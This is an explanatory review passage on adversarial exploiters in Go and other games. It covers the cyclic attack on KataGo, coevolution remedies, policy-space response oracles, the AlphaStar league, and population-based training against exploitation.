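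This depends on the game having no draws as well as no hidden information. Chess has no hidden information either, but a player in a drawn position may be able to set a trap that wins against a careless opponent and loses against a careful one. A player who doesn't know which kind of opponent they face has to choose between a safe draw and a gamble, even with perfect knowledge of chess.

A perfect Go player that chose its traps to beat KataGo might still do slightly worse against other opponents. If White wins with perfect play, a perfect player with Black starts from a lost position, and a trap made for KataGo may be the wrong one for a human. But once the human makes a mistake that changes the result, perfect play wins the game for Black. Amateurs make so many mistakes that the choice of trap would hardly matter. The rules of Go therefore don't require a player that beats KataGo to lose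 to amateurs.

The simulated robots differ because they move at the same time, so a goalkeeper who always dives the same way gives the kicker an easy shot. Exploiting one robot's habits could carry an unavoidable risk of losing to others, as in rock-paper-scissors. This makes it harder to tell how much of the robot exploiters' narrowness came from their training.

### Why real Go players still pay a price

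Actual programs can only estimate which Go positions are won, so a program may set a trap without detecting that the move throws away a win. Suppose a sound move wins 60 per cent of games against any strong opponent, while a trap wins 95 per cent against KataGo and 10 per cent against the others. A program that must choose one move for all opponents faces a trade-off much like the one in rock-paper-scissors. A program that could read further ahead might find that the sound move wins by force, and then it wouldn't need the trap.

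Training can also leave an exploiter weaker against other opponents, because each game it plays against KataGo is one it doesn't play against them. The cyclic exploiter got worse against the original KataGo network when it trained against later ones. A perfect player would have no reason to get worse, but new learning can overwrite old in a network of limited size, which may explain the exploiter's decline.

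*Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* describes the same danger for programs that learn while they compete. A program that changes its play to exploit one opponent can overfit to that opponent's behaviour and become easier for others to exploit. This can happen in any game, including one where theory allows exploitation without risk.

A program that can recognise its opponent can exploit that opponent while avoiding some of the loss of strength against others. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) extends an existing poker program so that it can use earlier hands to exploit an opponent's mistakes, which lets one network play differently against different opponents.

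The loss of strength in Go must therefore come from limits on training, network size and search. It is still unclear how much each contributes. Training an exploiter on a mixture of opponents would help to find out. In a demanding mixture based on the restricted Nash response, the exploiter would play frozen KataGo in a share p of its training games. In the rest, it would play a second network that keeps learning to beat it.

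Repeating this with several values of p would give a curve like the ones Johanson and colleagues drew for poker. It would show how many wins against KataGo the exploiter must give up to become harder to beat. Comparing the curves for small and large networks would show how much of that tradeoff comes from network size.

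## Does training against many opponents produce broader players?

Researchers in evolutionary computation were training players against one another long before KataGo. They generate many candidate players, keep the ones that score well, and combine and alter them to make new ones. In competitive coevolution, the scores come from games against other candidates evolving at the same time. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) treat this as the same method as self-play, and it can fail in the same ways.

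### How a run of wins can lead downhill

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, devised three simple number games to study these failures. They explain that in a game with cycles, a population can keep returning to strategies it has already tried, although every step looks like progress. They therefore distinguish how well a player does against its current opponents from how good it is by some outside measure.

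A made-up game of this kind shows how far apart the two can be. Each player is a pair of numbers, and higher numbers are better. When two players meet, they compare only the number on which they are closer together, and the higher one wins. Suppose each new player has to beat only the one before it:

| Player | Numbers | How it beats the player above | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 6 | – | 10 |
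| B | 5 and 4 | first number, 5 to 4 | 9 |
| C | 2 and 5 | second number, 5 to 4 | 7 |
| D | 3 and 1 | first number, 3 to 2 | 4 |

Each player beats its predecessor, but the sum falls from 10 to 4, and D is worse than A on both numbers.

The same game can reward over-specialisation. A player with the numbers 6 and 2 beats both A and B, because it is closer to each of them on the first number. Neither can exploit its very low second number, but C beats it 5 to 2 on that number. A beats C, so this player, A and C form the same triangle as the exploiter, KataGo and the amateur, respectively.

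Coevolution can also stall when every candidate beats all its opponents, or loses to all of them, because their equal scores give no reason to prefer one to another. Researchers call this a loss of gradient. Training the Go exploiter against gradually stronger victims avoided the same problem.

### Keeping old opponents

In the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed three remedies. *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network* (Lubberts and Miikkulainen, 2001) explains them and applies them to Go on very small boards.

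The first remedy is a hall of fame, which keeps the most successful player from each generation. New candidates play a random sample of these old champions as well as current opponents. In the number game, C would now have to play A, and would lose.

The second remedy, competitive fitness sharing, gives more credit for beating opponents that few others can beat. If D<sub>i</sub> is the set of opponents that player i defeats, and L<sub>j</sub> is the number of times opponent j has lost, the player's score is

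$$f_i = \sum_{j \in D_i} \frac{1}{L_j}$$

A player gets a full point for beating an opponent that no other player beats, but only a tenth of a point if it is one of ten players who beat that opponent. A player with one rare skill can therefore survive long enough to pass it on. The third remedy, shared sampling, reduces computation by picking a small set of opponents that differ in whom they can beat.

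Lubberts and Miikkulainen evolved two populations of networks. The "hosts" had to become good general players, and the "parasites" only had to find weaknesses in the hosts. The weaker side received komi (bonus points), added one point at a time, to keep the two evenly matched.

For comparison, they evolved networks against a single fixed opponent, GNU Go. These networks took 18 generations to beat GNU Go and then barely improved. The coevolved networks beat it after 5 generations, and from about generation 7 they also beat all the networks that had evolved against GNU Go. On average, coevolution needed 7 generations to beat GNU Go with all three remedies, 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing.

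This is a direct comparison of one opponent with many, but at a very low level of play. GNU Go was not designed for such small boards, and people could still beat the coevolved networks easily. The networks evolved against GNU Go probably stopped improving once they could beat it because further improvement brought no reward, so they were undertrained more than narrow.

### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

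Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) describe the problem more generally in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Self-play produces stronger and stronger players if a game is roughly transitive, but in a game with cycles, "stronger" has a clear meaning only relative to particular opponents.

Their approach separates a game into a transitive part, which a single rating for each player can describe, and a cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models, writes out the split. Let φ(v, w) be player v's average result against w, and f(v) its average result against the whole population. Then

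$$\phi_T(v, w) = f(v) - f(w), \qquad \phi_C(v, w) = \phi(v, w) - \phi_T(v, w)$$

The transitive part φ<sub>T</sub> is the difference between the two ratings, and the cyclic part φ<sub>C</sub> is whatever the ratings don't explain. *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that every player averages zero in a purely cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, so the ratings explain none of the results.

The Go triangle shows how much the split depends on the population. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so that the exploiter averages 0.94 against KataGo. Assume, as in the Elo example, that the amateur beats the exploiter 90 per cent of the time, and that KataGo always beats the amateur. The ratings for two populations are then:

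| Population | KataGo | Exploiter | Amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| KataGo, the exploiter and 98 equal amateurs | 0.97 | −0.77 | 0.00 |

In the first population, the three players have almost equal ratings and their results are almost entirely cyclic. In the second, the ratings look sensible and predict almost every game correctly, except the match between KataGo and the exploiter. There they predict a 1.75 advantage for KataGo, but the exploiter actually has a 0.94 advantage. Ratings from a population of mostly ordinary players can therefore work very well and still fail to reveal an exploiter.

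### Is Go shaped like a spinning top?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, describe a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. Players who try to lose are at the bottom point. Many styles of play in the middle beat each other in circles. The cycles shrink towards the top, near perfect play, where skill decides almost everything.

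"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has enormous cycles among strategies of middling skill. Two players could use their first moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they follow, then win or lose on purpose according to a table agreed in advance. The table can produce any pattern of results, including a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies in which each beats the next. Nobody would play like this, so it is surprising that ordinary training found a cycle that includes a superhuman program, in which the adversary beats the program, the program beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

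Whether the triangle refutes the spinning top depends on how one measures height. In the strictest version of the model, each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it. A cycle can't cross layers, so KataGo, the exploiter and the amateur would all have to be in the same layer. That layer would include both a program stronger than any human and a weak amateur, so it would be of little use for ranking players.

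Czarnecki and colleagues accept that real games don't have such neat layers, and propose a looser grouping called Nash clustering. The strategies that appear in the equilibrium mix of all strategies form the first cluster. Removing them and finding the equilibrium mix of the rest gives the second cluster, and so on. An earlier cluster as a whole at least breaks even against a later one, but its individual members can lose to members of later clusters.

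With the results assumed above, the equilibrium mix contains about 29 per cent KataGo, 36 per cent exploiter and 34 per cent amateur, so all three are in the first cluster. If a professional who loses to KataGo and always beats the other two joins the group, the professional takes the amateur's place in the first cluster, and the amateur drops to a later one. The exploiter stays in the first cluster with KataGo because nobody else beats KataGo. If the group also includes someone who knows the cyclic attack, plays sound Go and beats all the others, that person is alone in the first cluster.

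The exploiter's wins are consistent with the claim that cycles disappear at the very top of the game. Cycles must disappear there because no strategy can beat a perfect player on average over both colours, and a program that loses 97 per cent of its games to a novice-level opponent is far from perfect. But the wins do show that a program can be stronger than every human without having reached the narrow range near the top where cycles hardly matter.

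If height instead means average results against ordinary players, the exploiter is near the bottom and KataGo near the top. The cycle then spans almost the full height of the spinning top, but the picture shows cycles only among players of similar skill. Czarnecki and colleagues do warn that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that beats them, and they mention AlphaStar's exploiters as an example.

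"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" couldn't have settled whether training against many opponents produces broader Go players. It tested Go only on a 3-by-3 board, and it sampled about 1,000 players per game, mostly by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs. None of the sampled players had been trained to beat one particular opponent.

They also prove a result that favours training against many opponents. If the training population contains a complete cluster, any new player who beats every member must belong to a higher cluster. For example, a newcomer who only has to beat KataGo can be the exploiter, but one who must also beat the exploiter and the amateur needs reasonable ordinary play as well as a way to beat KataGo. In simulated learning on their sampled games, small populations cycled through the same strategies, but almost all populations above a certain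 size reached the strongest ones.

### Building a population step by step

Marc Lanctot and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as one that moves at random.
2. Play the existing policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
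3. Use the table to decide how often each policy should appear as an opponent. One option is the equilibrium mix.
4. Freeze the existing policies and train a new one against opponents drawn from that mix.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2.

Step 4 is victim-play against a mixture.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the mix helps. If the population starts with rock, the best response is paper. In the table for rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain anything against that mix. If the method had put all the weight on the newest policy, it would have kept cycling through rock, paper and scissors.

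In the Go triangle, PSRO could start with KataGo and add the exploiter. Because the exploiter beats KataGo, the equilibrium of those two is to always play the exploiter. The third policy would then have to beat only the exploiter, so it could be as weak as an amateur. The mix would include all three only after that policy was added. The fourth policy might then play like the professional in the earlier example, who loses to KataGo but does well against the mix as a whole. It might take several more rounds for a policy to learn both to beat KataGo and to play soundly.

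The method produces a population of policies and a set of probabilities for choosing among them, so even when it works, no single policy is necessarily broad. In rock-paper-scissors, each policy in the mix always makes the same throw. The mix is hard to exploit because the opponent doesn't know which policy it will meet.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind wanted *AlphaStar*, its StarCraft II program, to have a single policy that was good against everyone. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues built a league of AI players with different roles (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, mostly without knowing what the opponent is doing. Each player commands one of three races, which have different units and buildings.

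Every network in the league first learned to imitate human players by training on 971,000 recorded games. Twelve of them then trained for 44 days: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. From time to time the system froze a copy of one and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. By the end, the league had almost 900 of these opponents.

| | Trains against | System saves a copy | Restarts from the imitation network |
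|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | itself and the other main agents (35%), all past players (50%), past opponents that still cause it trouble (15%) | at regular intervals | never |
| Main exploiter | current main agents, with easier past versions mixed in if it wins under 20% | when it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | after every saved copy |
| League exploiter | all past players | when it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | 25% of the time after a saved copy |

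The main agents choose past opponents according to how hard they are to beat. If x<sub>B</sub> is an agent's win rate against opponent B, it meets B with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^k$$

where k sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Take k as 2, and suppose an agent wins 90, 50 and 5 per cent of its games against three past players. It then plays about 1 per cent of these games against the first, 22 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. If it chose at random, a rare strategy that beats it would be only one opponent among hundreds, and the agent could ignore it at almost no cost to its average.

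Main exploiters that are struggling use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, so that they still have a gradient to learn from. With the same three win rates, the shares become 23, 65 and 12 per cent, so most games are against an opponent of similar strength.

The league uses narrow players on purpose. A main exploiter only has to be good against the main agents, and Vinyals and colleagues expect exploiters to find strategies that other players could easily beat. DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to a friend who helps a StarCraft player practise by exposing that player's flaws, instead of trying to beat everyone. The main agent has to counter each exploit while still playing the rest of the league, so it can't just specialize against the newest exploiter.

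Restarting AlphaStar's exploiters pushes them to look for new strategies. An exploiter that kept its weights might go on refining the same trick, much as most of Tseng and colleagues' Go exploiters kept returning to rings. But AlphaStar's exploiters restart from a network that already plays better than most people, so they probably never became as weak in ordinary play as the Go exploiter.

### What the exploiters added

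Vinyals and colleagues repeated the training in a simpler setting, with one map and one race, and added the exploiters in stages:

| League | Main agent's Elo | League's score for resisting exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The 284-point Elo gap between the first and last rows corresponds to winning about 84 per cent of games. Adding narrow opponents therefore made the main agent stronger against test opponents outside its league. The last column measures the strength of the whole league, including the exploiters, so it doesn't show how hard the main agent alone is to exploit. No league added the same number of opponents that weren't exploiters, so the results don't show whether the gain came from the opponents being narrow or from there being more of them.

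A second experiment, without exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current players only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, mostly hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hard past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced almost the same Elo as the mixed method, but on average the agent won less than half its games against the past version it did worst against. Training only on past players prevented much of this forgetting but produced far weaker agents. The mixed method combined high Elo with less forgetting, so in this case broader training did not make the agents weaker.

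In the full league, the main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on, even though they kept restarting. This is good evidence that the main agents became harder to exploit, at least for an exploiter with limited time. The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players. But it played them under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't measure whether someone who played it repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

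### Fresh exploiters against a trained population

The more demanding test is to freeze the finished player and train new exploiters against it. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, did this in two small games. They trained one protagonist against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, alternating between training the opponents and training the protagonist. Each of the n + 1 networks trained for 25 million time steps. They then froze the protagonist and trained exploiters against it for up to 50 million time steps.

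In *Laser Tag*, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Against players trained by self-play, exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead, though some of these players were much harder to beat than others. Training players against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents generally raised that number. Exploiters needed almost twice as many steps when the population was 80, but each increase in population size helped less than the one before.

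With 80 opponents, that protection took about 2 billion training steps in all, and an exploiter needed fewer than 30 million, or about 1.5 per cent of that. Against players trained by self-play, an exploiter needed up to 60 per cent as many steps as the defender. Training against many opponents therefore almost doubled the number of steps an attack needed, but those steps were a far smaller share of the defender's training.

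The exploiters that kept training eventually beat the population-trained players on average too. Against the self-play players, the exploiters' average results got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training exploiters against self-play players is less stable. Training against a population therefore delayed the first successful attack, but by the end of the experiment it no longer protected players better than self-play did.

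The results were better in *Simple Push*, in which each of two players tries to be nearer than the other to a target. Only the defender knows which of two landmarks is the target, so the other player has to watch how the defender moves. When victims trained against two opponents, exploiters needed at least as many training steps as their victim had used. Using 4, 8 or 16 opponents made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the game has only a handful of basic strategies, while Laser Tag has many more variations.

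Simple Push also provides evidence that victims are easier to exploit when the exploiter controls more of their input, a question the robot experiments left open. Exploiters failed in the original game. The researchers then let each player send its opponent signals that had no effect on movement or scoring. Exploiters succeeded when there were 50 or more signals to choose from and failed when there were fewer than 25. The players' bodies stayed the same, so this is stronger evidence than the comparison between ants and humanoids.

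Both games are tiny compared with Go, and the researchers used only one kind of attack. They did not establish how many opponents a more complex game would require. Training against a population might be practical if that number depends on how many basic strategies a game has, but it won't be if the number grows with the number of possible positions.

### A league for Go

No one appears to have published a test of a league-trained Go program against newly trained exploiters. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence come closest, but they trained each victim against only the latest exploiter and developed each exploiter from the previous one. An AlphaStar-style league would keep the old exploiters as opponents, train several new ones at once, and regularly restart them.

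One obstacle is the amount of computation required. If each of eighty exploiters needed 293 GPU-days of extra training, as the one that beat the May 2024 KataGo network did, the total would be over 23,000 GPU-days, more than the original KataGo network took to train. A league could stop its exploiters much earlier, as AlphaStar's did, but might then miss attacks that take as long to develop as the ring did. Even in StarCraft, *TStarBot-X* (2020) had to try AlphaStar's method with five learning agents instead of twelve, and could generate games at only 1/73 of DeepMind's rate.

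Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the number of games that population training needs. *Simulation-Free PSRO* aims to do without the games that PSRO plays to fill in its table, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* aims to learn from fewer games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) changes what is trained, using language models to write policies as code that people can read. With a readable exploiter, Kellin Pelrine would not have had to reconstruct the cyclic attack in Go from game records.
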